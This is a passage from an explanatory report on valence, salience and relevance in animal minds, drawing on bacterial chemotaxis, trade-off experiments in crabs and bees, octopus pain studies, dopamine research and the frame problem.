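4. Over the next few seconds, chemical changes to the receptors bring the enzyme back to its usual level of activity, although the aspartate is still there.

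Because of this last step, the bacterium responds to changes in concentration rather than to the concentration itself. In effect, it compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago. If there is more aspartate than before, it keeps going, so it drifts towards the source without detecting which direction the source is in.

Repellents act on the same enzyme in the opposite direction. A bacterium that meets an attractant and a repellent together responds to their net effect, so the amount of CheY with phosphate reflects good and bad things on a single scale. This comes close to a common currency, even though the cell has no neurons. Julius Adler, who pioneered the study of chemotaxis in the 1960s, found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food, so here too something can have positive valence without being beneficial.

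If functional valence is just a positive or negative value that guides behaviour, bacteria have it, but this doesn't settle whether they feel anything. Mikhalevich points out that if valence is always felt, and approach and avoidance are reliable signs of it, then bacteria may be conscious. She treats this as an apparent problem for such accounts rather than a refutation. She quotes the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who sees no reason to think that evaluations must always be felt, and who links feeling to a more open-ended ability to learn what one's own actions bring about. His seems the better response to the case of bacteria, since every step of their behaviour can be explained without reference to feeling.

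A bacterium's memory lasts seconds, and it does not learn that an attractant has bad consequences. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can learn something like this about salt. It later moves towards a salt concentration at which it has been feeding, and away from one at which it has gone hungry for a few hours. Yuichi Iino and his colleagues in Tokyo traced much of this learning to a single salt-sensing neuron and its connections. A fall in salt excites the neuron. Whether the worm then turns back or carries on depends on how the present concentration compares with the one it remembers, and on whether it had food there.

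The same concentration of salt can be positive for one worm and negative for another with the same senses. Salt is not food, and its valence depends on whether the individual worm has encountered it with food or with hunger.

Mather would restrict affect to choices that draw on learning or that involve a set of actions in a complex situation, because otherwise every reflex would involve affect. This excludes the bacterium, but a learning requirement alone would not exclude the worm.

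The worm also weighs good things against bad ones. Researchers put a barrier of copper or fructose, both harmful to the worm, between it and diacetyl, an odour that usually means food. Brown and Birch report that worms are more likely to cross when the odour is stronger and the barrier weaker, and when they have not eaten for a few hours. In some decisions of this kind, two sensory neurons feed into a third, which adds up the signals for and against crossing. Hunger makes crossing more likely by suppressing a feedback loop that would otherwise strengthen the fructose signal. This simple mechanism is enough for the worm to weigh good against bad, and Brown and Birch find no evidence in it that the worm represents the food, the barrier or its own hunger. They do not claim that the worm definitely feels nothing, and some evidence suggests that it can learn about places.

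### Trade-offs in crabs and bees

Brown and Birch define a motivational trade-off as behaviour that results from an animal balancing different motivations when it acts. They exclude cases in which evolution has already set the balance. A parasitoid wasp, for example, has to decide when to stop laying eggs in one patch of caterpillars and look for another. Some species follow a rule in which the chance of leaving depends on how many hosts they have met. The rule works well on average, but a wasp can follow it without finding one patch better than another.

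Cabanac's rats behaved differently. They had to go along a tunnel to reach a sweetened liquid, and they drank more when the tunnel was warmer and when the liquid was sweeter. The amounts changed smoothly, so Cabanac and his colleague Balasko could predict how much rats would drink at a new combination of temperature and sweetness. Cabanac concluded that the cold felt bad, the sweetness felt good, and a rat carried on as long as the experience felt good on balance.

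Appel and Elwood tested hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, they housed crabs in either a preferred or a less preferred kind of shell, fitted to give electric shocks to the abdomen. In one 2009 study, they started at a low voltage and slowly raised it. The kind of shell didn't affect the voltage at which crabs first flinched, but crabs in the less preferred shells got out at a lower voltage. In another 2009 study, every crab received ten shocks of the same voltage, 20 seconds apart, and more crabs abandoned the less preferred shells than the preferred ones.

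The crabs seem to have detected the shocks equally well in both kinds of shell but put up with stronger ones to keep a good shell. If a preferred shell had simply blocked part of the current, crabs in it should also have needed a higher voltage to flinch, and they didn't. Crabs also put up with stronger shocks when the water smelled of a predator. For 24 hours after a shock, they were readier to investigate and choose other shells.

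In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) asked whether bees could make such a trade-off from memory. They tested 41 bees from eight colonies in an arena with four feeders. Two feeders, marked with one colour, always held a 40 per cent sugar solution. The other two, marked with a different colour, held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. Each bee first foraged with all the feeders at room temperature. After a 45-minute break, it foraged again with the first pair heated to a harmful 55 °C.

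In a group of ten bees, heating one pair of four equally sweet feeders reduced that pair's share of visits from 0.5 to 0.3. The weaker the solution in the cool feeders, the more often bees fed from the hot ones. Across the 32 bees in the main comparison, the sweetness of the other feeders affected choices more strongly when the feeders with 40 per cent sugar solution were hot (P = 0.039). This evidence is not overwhelming. Every bee met the cool condition first, so practice may explain part of the change, but it does not easily explain why bees avoided the hot feeders when all four were equally sweet.

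Bees can't tell how sweet an unscented solution is without tasting it. At first they landed on a feeder and left without feeding an average of 2.45 times per foraging trip. By the last trip this had fallen to 1.09, which suggests they had learned to choose by colour or position. In a follow-up, ten bees landed in the same pattern even though the feeders were empty during the test, so the valence that guided them was attached to something they remembered.

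Brown and Birch think such experiments refute the view that insects are mere reflex machines. But trade-offs are not strong evidence of sentience, by which they mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, because several mechanisms could produce them:

| Mechanism | How it settles the trade-off | Felt valence? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | The animal considers its feelings along with other information | Yes |
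| Automatic affective competition | It feels, imagines or remembers several good and bad things at once, and their relative strength determines what it does | Yes |
| Attention capture | States compete outside consciousness until one becomes a feeling and drives action | Yes |
| Affectively learned habits | Earlier feelings trained the choice | Yes, but not necessarily at the time of choice |
| Unconscious capture | One unfelt drive suppresses another, as hunger does in the roundworm | No |
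| Unconsciously learned habits | An unfelt reward signal trained the choice | No |
| Fixed decision rule | Evolution supplied an inflexible rule, as in the parasitoid wasps | No |

The bees' choices from memory fit either kind of learned habit, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the heat felt bad when they learned about it. We also don't know whether people need feelings to make trade-offs. Brown and Birch know of no one who has investigated this, and researchers have no reliable way to separate conscious from unconscious affect.

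Pain may also be a poor currency. It takes over attention and makes other tasks harder, such as telling high tones from low ones. People in pain give too much weight to stopping it now, even relative to avoiding worse pain later. A person with a stubbed toe may need willpower just to think about her appointment, which would be surprising if the pain were simply something to weigh against it. Brown and Birch suggest that feelings may instead drive an older way of making decisions, which pushes the animal to act and doesn't depend on clear thinking.

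Experiments could test whether pain affects bees by seizing their attention. If it does, bees might need more sugar to stay on a hot feeder than to choose one from memory. Brown and Birch judge that the trade-offs made by rats, iguanas, fishes, hermit crabs and bees have some of the features that point towards sentience, such as drawing on several senses, on memory or on a representation of things in the world. They find none of these features in the roundworm's trade-offs. The existing trade-off experiments are strong evidence of functional valence, though, since crabs and bees adjust their behaviour to how good and how bad their options are.

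### The octopus experiment

Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain* describes how Robyn Crook of San Francisco State University tested octopuses with a method that researchers use to detect pain in rats and mice. She placed a Bock's pygmy octopus between two chambers, one with striped walls and one with spotted walls, and recorded where it lingered. The next day she injected a small amount of dilute acetic acid under the skin of one arm and confined the octopus to the chamber it had preferred. When it could choose again, it avoided that chamber. Eight octopuses received the acid, and their preference changed after a single training session. Octopuses that received salt water instead showed no such change.

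Crook also tested whether relief from the acid would change which chamber octopuses preferred. After injecting some octopuses with acid, she gave them lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, in the chamber they had liked less, and they came to prefer that chamber. Lidocaine did not have this effect on octopuses that had not received acid, so the drug was not simply attractive in itself. All the octopuses injected with acid groomed the injection site, and lidocaine stopped this too. In separate recordings from the nerves that connect the arms to the brain, acid caused more than half an hour of activity, which lidocaine quickly stopped.

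This is better evidence of felt valence than the trade-offs are. A withdrawal reflex would protect the arm but would not make an octopus avoid stripes later, and the preference for relief suggests an unpleasant state that continued after the injection. But the groups were small, and an unfelt signal could in principle train an animal to avoid a place. The roundworm learns to avoid a salt concentration it associates with hunger, and few people would take that alone as proof that hunger feels bad to it. The argument for the octopus depends on how well the avoidance, the relief, the grooming and the recordings fit together.

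Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, propose a more demanding kind of test for animals in general. An animal would smell one odour while it was hungry or under threat and another while it was not, and then have to pick out the odour it had smelled in the worse state. To succeed, it would need to use its own past state as information, which avoiding a striped chamber does not require. Such a test would rule out some of the simpler explanations, but it would not provide absolute proof of pain, which Mather thinks is impossible in other animals.

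### Chalmers's Vulcan

The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a Vulcan that is conscious and can see, hear and think, but nothing it experiences feels good or bad to it. *The semantic indeterminacy of sentience* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2024) points out that the Vulcans of *Star Trek* are different, because they have emotions and suppress them. Chalmers asks whether his Vulcan would matter morally. We can also use it to test whether an umwelt needs valence, by asking whether it would have an umwelt in Uexküll's meadow.

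According to SelfAwarePatterns, Birch grants that a Vulcan would probably still have preferences about outcomes and would reason about them using what it perceives. Suppose it wants to catalogue the flowers, and walks round a bed of nettles because stings would slow it down. The flowers and the nettles both matter to its project, and it has to tell them apart. On the functional reading, then, the Vulcan has an umwelt, and felt valence is not necessary for one. The Vulcan does have functional valence, because it prefers some outcomes to others and these preferences guide what it does.

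Birch would not call these preferences valence. SelfAwarePatterns suspects he uses the word for something richer that includes arousal and impulses to act. In this report's terms, they disagree only about felt valence, which everyone agrees the Vulcan lacks.

A more radical objection is that the Vulcan, having no feelings, would never act. Mikhalevich quotes the neuroscientists Axel Cleeremans and Catherine Tallon-Baudry, who ask why we would do anything at all if doing it did nothing to us. If only felt value can motivate a creature, the Vulcan would have no reason to act, whatever it said it preferred. The bacterium suggests that value can guide movement without feeling, at least in a simple organism. Mikhalevich warns that this does not show that unfelt value could motivate a more complex organism, and we cannot check by studying a Vulcan because Vulcans are hypothetical.

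To test whether functional valence is necessary, we have to take away the preferences as well. On the functional reading, a being that saw the whole meadow but preferred nothing in it to anything else would have no umwelt, because nothing would matter to it. This follows from the definition, so we learn nothing new about animals from it.

On the experiential reading, by contrast, the Vulcan does experience a world, because it sees the meadow from where it stands, in whatever colours its eyes and brain provide. If this is possible, felt valence is not necessary for an umwelt. Uexküll might object that the things in an umwelt have meanings for its subject. He described how a hermit crab treats the same sea anemone as protection for its shell, as a substitute shell or as food, depending on what it lacks. But a thing can have a use without giving pleasure, as the Vulcan's flowers do.

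The indifferent being is harder to classify. With nothing to make it act, it would have a perception world but hardly any effect world, and Uexküll thought an umwelt needed both. But if "umwelt" means only the world an individual experiences, then the indifferent being has one, and an umwelt doesn't require even functional valence.

Both answers assume that experience without felt valence is possible. Some patients with pain asymbolia recognise that they are in pain but do not mind it, so a sensation can lose its usual unpleasantness. But that is far from having a mind in which nothing feels good or bad. Brown and Birch mention "microvalences", such as a slight fondness for one coffee cup over another, and one could argue that every experience has at least some valence. If that were true of all possible experience, there could be no Vulcans, and every experienced world would include something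 felt as good or bad. But we can't establish what is true of all possible minds by studying how people feel about cups.

Mitchell calls the umwelt an experienced world and says it entails valence. If he means felt valence, a Vulcan would be a counterexample, provided one could exist. If he means functional valence, only the indifferent being would be a counterexample, and no known animal is like that.

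## How salience and relevance differ from valence and from each other

Salience is the priority a thing has in attention or the control of action at a given moment. Relevance is its bearing on a system's current needs or goals. Both usually come with valence. A wasp in a moving car is unpleasant, it takes the driver's attention off the road, and it bears on whether she gets home safely. We need cases in which one occurs without the others to find out whether Mitchell's list contains three features or one feature under three names.

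### Where priority comes from

A thing can take priority because it stands out or because someone is looking for it. A red coat in a crowd of grey ones catches the eye even of people who have no interest in coats. This stimulus-driven priority depends on contrast, so the same coat would not stand out in a crowd of red ones. Need-driven priority depends on the observer. Someone looking for a friend who is wearing a grey coat will notice grey coats that others ignore.

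Many vision scientists use "salience" only for the stimulus-driven kind. Fecteau and Munoz (2006), in *Salience, relevance, and firing*, call the need-driven kind "relevance" and use "priority" for the two combined. Here, "salience" means priority from either source. Relevance is separate, because something can matter to a person's needs without getting any of her attention, such as a gas leak she cannot smell.

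A priority map combines the two sources. It gives every location in view a single number, and attention goes to the location with the highest. In simplified form, the number for a location x is

priority(x) = a × contrast(x) + b × match(x)

Contrast is how much x differs from its surroundings, match is how well it fits what the observer is looking for, and the weights a and b determine how much each counts. Suppose the red coat has a contrast of 0.9 and a match of 0.1, while the friend's coat has a contrast of 0.1 and a match of 0.8. With both weights at 1, the red coat scores higher, by 1.0 to 0.9. If the observer searches harder and b rises to 2, the friend's coat scores higher, by 1.7 to 1.1.

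Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, wrote a program that computes stimulus-driven salience. It measures contrast in colour, brightness and orientation separately and adds the results into one map. Attention goes first to the highest point on the map. The program then suppresses that point for a while, so that attention moves to the next highest instead of staying where it is.

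Nothing in a priority map marks a location as good or bad, so a snake and a strawberry can have the same priority. Priority is also comparative, whereas valence need not be. *Neuronal representations of value* describes a similar contrast between two parts of the brain. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, respond to an option in the same way whatever else is on offer. Neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, respond to a location's share of the total value of all the locations. If there are two locations worth 2 each, each has half the total. If a third worth 4 is added, their shares fall to a quarter each, although neither has become any worse. The parietal neurons signal relative value, but their signals behave as priority should, since attention given to one thing is not available for another.

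### Value and salience in the brain

An experiment that uses only rewards cannot separate value from salience, because a bigger reward is both better and more worth attending to. To separate them, researchers have to include bad outcomes. Suppose that a puff of air in the face is exactly as bad for a monkey as a sip of juice is good:

| What a cue predicts | Value | Salience |
|---|---|---|
| Juice for certain | +1 | 1 |
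| Juice half the time | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A puff half the time | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A puff for certain | −1 | 1 |

A neuron that tracks value and a neuron that tracks salience would respond identically in the first three rows and in opposite ways in the last two.

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical messenger, into many other brain regions. They fire more when an animal gets an unexpected reward or meets a cue that predicts one, so many researchers thought they signalled value. If so, they should fire less when something bad is coming. Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009), in *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*, tested this on two macaque monkeys with roughly the design in the table. In some blocks of trials, three cues on a screen predicted apple juice with a probability of 100, 50 or 0 per cent. In other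 blocks, three different cues predicted an air puff with the same probabilities. The monkeys licked more when juice was more likely and blinked more when a puff was more likely, so they had learned what the cues meant.

The team recorded from 103 neurons whose electrical properties suggested they were dopamine neurons. The cue for a puff that was certain to come inhibited 24 of them, as the value hypothesis predicts. It excited 38, which on average also responded more strongly the more likely the juice was. The responses of these 38 matched the salience column, since they fired for both good and bad prospects. Their response was also related to how quickly the monkey turned its eyes to the cue, but only after the monkey had learned to connect the cue with juice or a puff.

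Matsumoto and Hikosaka warn that dividing the neurons into two types is too simple. The remaining 41 neurons did not respond significantly to the cue. When the puff itself arrived without warning, it inhibited 47 neurons and excited only 11, so many neurons changed group depending on whether the monkey met the cue or the puff. They suggest that the cue might excite more neurons because an animal does well to look at a meaningful cue before judging whether it predicts something good or bad.

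Kahnt, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Disentangling neural representations of value and salience in the human brain*, looked for the same separation in people. Volunteers in a brain scanner predicted good and bad outcomes that they could not affect. Value and salience had independent effects on how fast they responded. The study examined patterns of activity across many small volumes of the brain, rather than how active a whole region was. In the back of the parietal cortex, these patterns carried information about value in the upper part and about salience in the lower part. In the orbitofrontal cortex, they tracked value in a similar way for good and bad outcomes, which suggests that this region puts both on one scale.

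Other imaging studies find the same distinction in more brain regions, along with some overlap. *Anatomical and functional organization of the human substantia nigra and its connections* reports a gambling task in which three parts of a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons all responded to winning and losing money, but only one responded more to wins than to losses. *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* describes a study in which people looked at pictures of foods and decided whether they would eat them later. Several brain areas responded strongly to both the foods people liked most and those they disliked most. The ventral striatum, one of the main targets of dopamine neurons, tracked both value and salience, so the two signals can share a region.

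### What later work changed

Later researchers have mostly kept the distinction between value and salience, but they disagree about which dopamine neurons signal which. Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2010), in *Dopamine in motivational control*, proposed several types of dopamine neuron, connected with different brain networks. Wang and Tsien (2011), in *Convergent Processing of Both Positive and Negative Motivational Signals*, found that dropping or shaking mice suppressed most of the probable dopamine neurons they recorded and excited about a quarter, although up to 89 per cent responded to a tone that predicted food. So the mix of responses seems to vary with the species, the part of the midbrain and the kind of bad event.

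Schultz (2016), in *Dopamine reward prediction-error signalling*, divides the signal by time instead. On his account, a dopamine response starts with a brief burst to almost any noticeable event and quickly turns into a response to the event's value. The early burst in neurons excited by air puffs might therefore reflect the puff's physical jolt rather than its unpleasantness. His account also implies that the brain registers that something has happened (salience) before it registers whether the thing is good (valence).

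A sip of juice and an air puff also reach the brain through different senses, which may explain a difference in response. Loh, Hurh and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus*, avoided this problem by changing the valence of a single taste. They infused sugar solution directly into rats' mouths and then injected lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. A comparison group got the same sugar and the same injection a day apart. When next tasted, the sugar suppressed dopamine release in the rats that had learned to connect it with illness, much as bitter quinine does in untrained rats. Release in the comparison group did not change. Dopamine neuron activity recovered after repeated exposure to sugar without illness.

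This is good evidence that dopamine tracks valence in the region where Loh and colleagues measured it, the outer part of the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum), because the sugar was the same before and after and the rats were neither hungry nor thirsty. They chose this region partly because dopamine in a neighbouring one may track salience, so their result does not refute Matsumoto and Hikosaka's.

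Recordings show only what a neuron responds to, so another test is to switch the neuron on artificially. If its signal carries salience without valence, this should neither attract nor repel the animal. According to *Functional diversity of dopamine axons in prefrontal cortex during classical conditioning*, stimulating dopamine fibres in the middle of the prefrontal cortex usually does neither, though there is at least one conflicting report. A signal can also respond to bad things without being unpleasant itself. Although dopamine in the rear part of the striatum responds to threats and not to rewards, *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports that mice showed no detectable aversion when researchers stimulated its release, even at high power. The stimulation did strengthen the link between a situation and an action.

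O'Doherty (2014), in *The problem with value*, urges caution about all such labels, because activity that looks like a value signal may instead reflect which outcome is coming or how the body is preparing for it. He is right that no single recording settles what a neuron's activity stands for. The case for separating valence from salience is stronger than that, because it also draws on reaction times, eye movements and artificial stimulation. But monkeys, rats and people have both signals, so this evidence doesn't show whether an animal could have one without the other.

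### What relevance is relative to

Nothing is relevant in itself. A thing is relevant to a particular system with a particular need or goal, and it stops being relevant when the need goes away. Uexküll's hermit crab is a good example because the object stays the same throughout. These crabs carry sea anemones on their shells, and the anemones protect them from squid. Von Uexküll describes three encounters:

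| What experimenters had done to the crab | What it did with the anemone | Uexküll's name for this |
|---|---|---|
| Taken away its own anemones | Planted it on its shell | Protective tone |
| Taken away its shell as well | Tried to crawl into it | Dwelling tone |
| Left it its shell and anemone but starved it | Began to eat it | Feeding tone |

In all three cases, the anemone attracts the crab and takes priority over other things, so its valence is positive and its salience is high. But it is relevant to a different need in each case. The crab could not use a single number for how good the anemone was to choose whether to wear it, enter it or eat it.

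Uexküll's tones resemble Gibson's affordances, the actions a thing makes possible for an animal. Both depend on the animal's body and abilities. Uexküll describes a dog that had learned to jump onto a chair on the command "chair". When someone took the chair away and repeated the command, the dog jumped onto boxes, shelves and overturned footstools, many of which no person would sit on. In a painting of a room as a dog finds it, Uexküll gives the swivel stool no "sitting tone", because it is too smooth for a dog.

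Gibson took the idea of affordances partly from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who wrote about objects that seem to invite us to do things with them. Lewin's English translators called this quality "valence", though the word has a different meaning in this report. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), Gibson explains that affordances, unlike Lewin's valence, do not change with the animal's needs. A letter box affords posting letters even to someone with no letter to post, though it seems to invite only people who have one. Similarly, an anemone affords eating to a crab that has just eaten, though it is not relevant to the crab's hunger until the crab is hungry again.

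The crab without a shell is a difficult case for both ideas. It never managed to get inside the anemone, so the anemone had a dwelling tone but did not afford dwelling. An affordance is what an animal can actually do with a thing, whereas Uexküll's tone is what the animal takes the thing to be for, and it can be wrong. Relevance can also be either actual or perceived. Something may bear on a need without the animal noticing, or the animal may treat something as relevant to a need when it isn't.

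The need that makes something relevant can also belong to someone else. Uexküll writes that guide dogs are hard to train because they must notice things that interest only the blind person, such as a kerb or an open window above the dog's head. A trained dog gives the window priority and steers round it. The window is relevant to the person's safety, but it is relevant to the dog's own needs only through what the dog gains by doing its job. Dennett's elevators raised the same problem for the functional reading, although the dog, unlike the elevators, has needs of its own.

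### Wanting what was always disgusting

If relevance depends on need, a new need should be able to change what an animal does before it has learned anything. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this by making rats short of sodium, which they had never been because laboratory food contains enough salt.

1. When a particular metal lever came out of the wall, with its own sound, a tube delivered very salty water into the rat's mouth. At 9 per cent sodium chloride, it was about three times as salty as the sea. Another lever on the opposite wall came before sugar water, and a third came before nothing.
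2. Over at least 50 pairings, the twelve rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and they sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.
3. One night the researchers gave the rats two drugs that together mimic a severe shortage of sodium.
4. The next day the levers came out again, with no liquid, so the rats could not find out that salt water now tasted good to them.

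The first time the rats saw the salt lever in this state, they went to it, grasped it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more inclined to chew metal. When they later got the salt water again, they licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do with tastes they like. After they had had free access to salt for several days, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the 9 per cent solution since the test day.

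An animal that relied only on how rewarding a cue had been in the past would have kept away from the lever, because every experience of it had been bad. The rats must have remembered what the lever predicted (a salty taste) separately from how unpleasant the taste had been, and then worked out its value afresh from the state they were in. Robinson and Berridge describe this with a model that, leaving out rewards further in the future, comes to

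wanting = r + log κ

Here r is the learned value of the cue and κ is a factor for the brain's current state. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and wanting equals r. In a state of need, κ is much larger. To use invented numbers, if r is −2 and log κ rises from 0 to 3, wanting goes from −2 to +1. This change of sign depends on addition, because multiplying a negative value by a positive factor could only have made the lever more or less repulsive.

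The equation doesn't explain why the sodium shortage made only the cue for salt attractive. If the same amount were added for every cue, the control lever would have become attractive too. The model therefore also needs relevance, to direct the effect of the shortage to the cue for salt. The need determined which cue was relevant, and that cue's valence then changed sign. Its salience, in the sense of priority, was high both before and after, since the rats were attending to the lever even when they pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

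This last point is easy to miss because Robinson and Berridge call what changed "incentive salience". They mean the pull that makes an animal approach a cue, which has a direction as well as a strength, whereas Matsumoto and Hikosaka's salience has no direction. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides reward into three separable components: incentive salience or "wanting", "liking", and learning. The quotation marks mean that neither "wanting" nor "liking" has to be conscious. So the salt lever result does not show that the rats felt a craving, though most of them also made the faces and tongue movements of "liking" shortly before the lever withdrew.

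Rats do not always adjust so quickly. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, rats that had learned an action to get salt often failed to repeat it when they first lacked sodium, until they had tasted salt in that state. They suggest that a distinctive cue can take on new value at once, while a remembered action cannot. They also acknowledge that learning to approach the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to see a metal lever as attractive. So a new need does not immediately affect everything an animal knows that is relevant to it.

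### The frame problem

The rats had three levers, and only one was related to salt. An animal outside a laboratory has countless things around it, almost none of which matter at a given moment, and it doesn't have time to check each one.

This difficulty came into philosophy from artificial intelligence. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted to describe actions in formal logic, so that a program could deduce what would happen if it performed them. They found that they had to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, because logic does not assume that everything else stays the same. For example, the program needed the statement "painting a block does not move it". With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, it could need nearly 100,000 such statements. They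 called this the frame problem.

Logicians have largely solved it in that form. Roughly, they write one rule for each property, under which the property holds after an action if the action brought it about, or if it already held and the action did not end it. This takes 1,000 rules instead of 100,000.

Philosophers think a harder problem remains. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a series of robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb, and pulls out the trolley that holds the battery. The bomb is on the trolley too. The robot knew this but did not work out that moving the trolley would also move the bomb. Its designers build a second robot to deduce all the consequences of its actions. It has just proved that moving the trolley will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how far the wheels will turn,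 when the bomb goes off. A third robot is built to sort consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, setting aside thousands of consequences it has found to be irrelevant, when the bomb goes off.

The third robot's mistake was to try to establish irrelevance case by case. There are too many cases to check. Someone who knows 1,000 facts has nearly half a million pairs of facts that might be important together, and far more groups of three or more. A rule for which of them to consider would help only if she knew when the rule applied, which is another question about relevance.

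Uexküll's tick does not have this problem, because evolution has limited her to a few cues, each with its own response, though this also makes her behaviour rigid. The problem becomes serious for an animal that can use almost anything, and it is a reason to doubt that valence automatically provides relevance. For example, an animal may know that being blown up would be bad and still not notice that the bomb is on the trolley.

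### Is relevance beyond computation?

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and his colleagues use the term "relevance realization" for the ability to find what matters. In *Relevance realization and the emerging framework in cognitive science*, Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) argue that there can be no theory of relevance itself, because relevant things have nothing in common beyond being relevant. They compare relevance to biological fitness. No single trait makes every organism fit, since speed helps a hare and slowness helps a sloth, but Darwin could still explain how organisms come to be fit. They think a theory should likewise explain the process by which the brain finds what is relevant. They propose that no part of the brain needs a list of relevant things, because the brain keeps adjusting trade-offs, such as whether to keep using a known source of food or look for a better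 one, and whether to lump cases together or attend to their differences.

Nothing so far rules out a computer doing the same. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues, 2024) argues that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms find what is relevant. The argument is that an algorithm needs a well-defined problem, with a fixed set of possible states and rules for moving between them. Organisms live in a "large world", where problems seldom come in that form and nobody could list in advance everything that might matter. An organism therefore has to turn its ill-defined situation into a definite problem before it can follow any rule. If another algorithm did this, it would need a well-defined problem of its own, and so on without end. On the paper's account, organisms from bacteria to humans can find what is relevant because they continually build and maintain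 themselves, and so have goals that nobody gave them.

The regress is the weakest step. It assumes that a system must treat picking out relevant things as a problem before it can pick them out. *E. coli* has receptors that bind aspartate but not most other molecules, and no process in the cell decides that aspartate is relevant. It has those receptors because of its ancestors' history. A program could likewise begin with a mechanism already in place, and one that learns need not begin with a complete list of what matters. Jaeger and colleagues can answer that a designer chose the program's starting mechanism, whereas the bacterium's belongs to a living thing that made itself. That difference may be important, but it concerns whose goals are involved, not whether an algorithm could select what is relevant.

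Their argument that uses cannot be listed is better. A screwdriver can open tins, wedge doors and spear fish, and listing all its uses seems hopeless. That alone does not rule out an algorithm, since nobody can list all the prime numbers either, yet a short program can find as many as we like. Jaeger and colleagues could fairly reply that mathematicians have defined in advance what counts as a prime, while nothing defines in advance what counts as a use. But the lack of a definition makes the task hard for organisms too, as when the crab tried and failed to live in an anemone, and nobody has shown that organisms can find uses that no program could find.

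Richard Samuels argued in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance* (2010) that some arguments against computational theories of the mind assume people are much better at finding what is relevant than they are. People regularly overlook things they know. For example, someone may hear a forecast of rain and still leave home without an umbrella. If people find what is relevant quickly but make mistakes, a program does not have to be perfect to match them. Samuels thinks relevance remains a hard research problem for every theory of the mind, rather than a special objection to computational ones.

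Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, propose a system of many specialised processes that work in parallel, each ready to respond to its own kind of thing. The processes compete, and the winner broadcasts its message to all the others, which may prompt new responses. No central process has to search everything the system knows, because each specialised process checks only whether the current message is relevant to it. This shows how a computational system could avoid the failure of Dennett's third robot, but it doesn't explain where the specialised processes come from or why the most relevant one should win.

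Another reply is that if a bacterium's chemistry follows laws that a computer can calculate, a sufficiently detailed simulated bacterium would swim towards simulated aspartate just as a real one swims towards real aspartate. Someone who agrees with Jaeger and colleagues could say that the simulated bacterium has nothing at stake, because it cannot starve. The real disagreement seems to be about these stakes. There is little support so far for the claim that a computer cannot select what an organism would select. It is more plausible that nothing would be relevant *to the computer*, but that depends on whether relevance requires a system to have its own stakes.

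### Are the three features independent?

For individual things, it is possible to find a case in which each feature is missing while the other two are present.

| Missing feature | Example | The other two features |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | A boulder that marks where a guide must turn | She looks out for it, and it bears on her route |
| Salience | A pool near a thirsty zebra that has just seen a lion | Water is good for the zebra and bears on its thirst |
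| Relevance | A burst of harmless noise near a mouse | Mice react to it and avoid it |

The boulder example comes from Uexküll, who describes how a local guide follows a path by rocks and trees that mean nothing to a stranger. The boulder matters to the guide for the information it gives her, even if she is also glad to see it, because she would be just as interested in it if it marked a place where she had gone wrong. The zebra's water is as good as before and its thirst is as real, but for now the lion determines everything the zebra does. As for the mouse, *Noise-evoked dopamine dynamics in the nucleus accumbens and tail of the striatum* reports that many animals avoid salient sounds even when these are not linked to a specific danger, which suggests that such sounds have an inborn negative valence for rodents.

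The mouse is the least certain case. The laboratory has no predators, so the noise doesn't affect whether one catches the mouse, but someone could still argue that the noise is relevant to the mouse's need to avoid them. They could also argue that the mouse has a goal of getting away from the noise, but then anything with negative valence would automatically be relevant to the goal of avoiding it.

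Valence and relevance are harder to separate in a whole system than in a single thing. The boulder is neutral, but it is relevant only because the guide would rather reach her destination than not, and that preference is a case of functional valence. If she had no preferences, she would have no goals for the boulder to be relevant to. A system with valence must also have relevance if getting what is good and avoiding what is bad count as goals. It could have valence without relevance only on a stricter view, where relevance requires a need that the system must meet to survive.

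Whether a system has salience depends on what counts as priority. A bacterium adds up attractants and repellents into one total without needing to prioritise one over another. If any effect on movement counts as priority, salience too follows from functional valence. But if priority requires competition, as it does for the zebra, only systems that cannot respond to everything at once have it. On the looser definitions, any system with functional valence also has salience and relevance, so Mitchell's list of three features reduces to one.

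## What it takes to have a model of the world centred on oneself

Mitchell describes an umwelt as a self-centred map of the things an organism can detect and cares about. Valence, salience and relevance account for what the organism cares about, but such a map also needs a centre, a model and a world. Something can have one of these without the others. A car's parking sensor measures every distance from the car's bumper, so it has a centre, but it keeps no record of a wall once the wall is out of range. A road atlas models a country but has no centre, since it is the same for every driver.

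### A centre without a self

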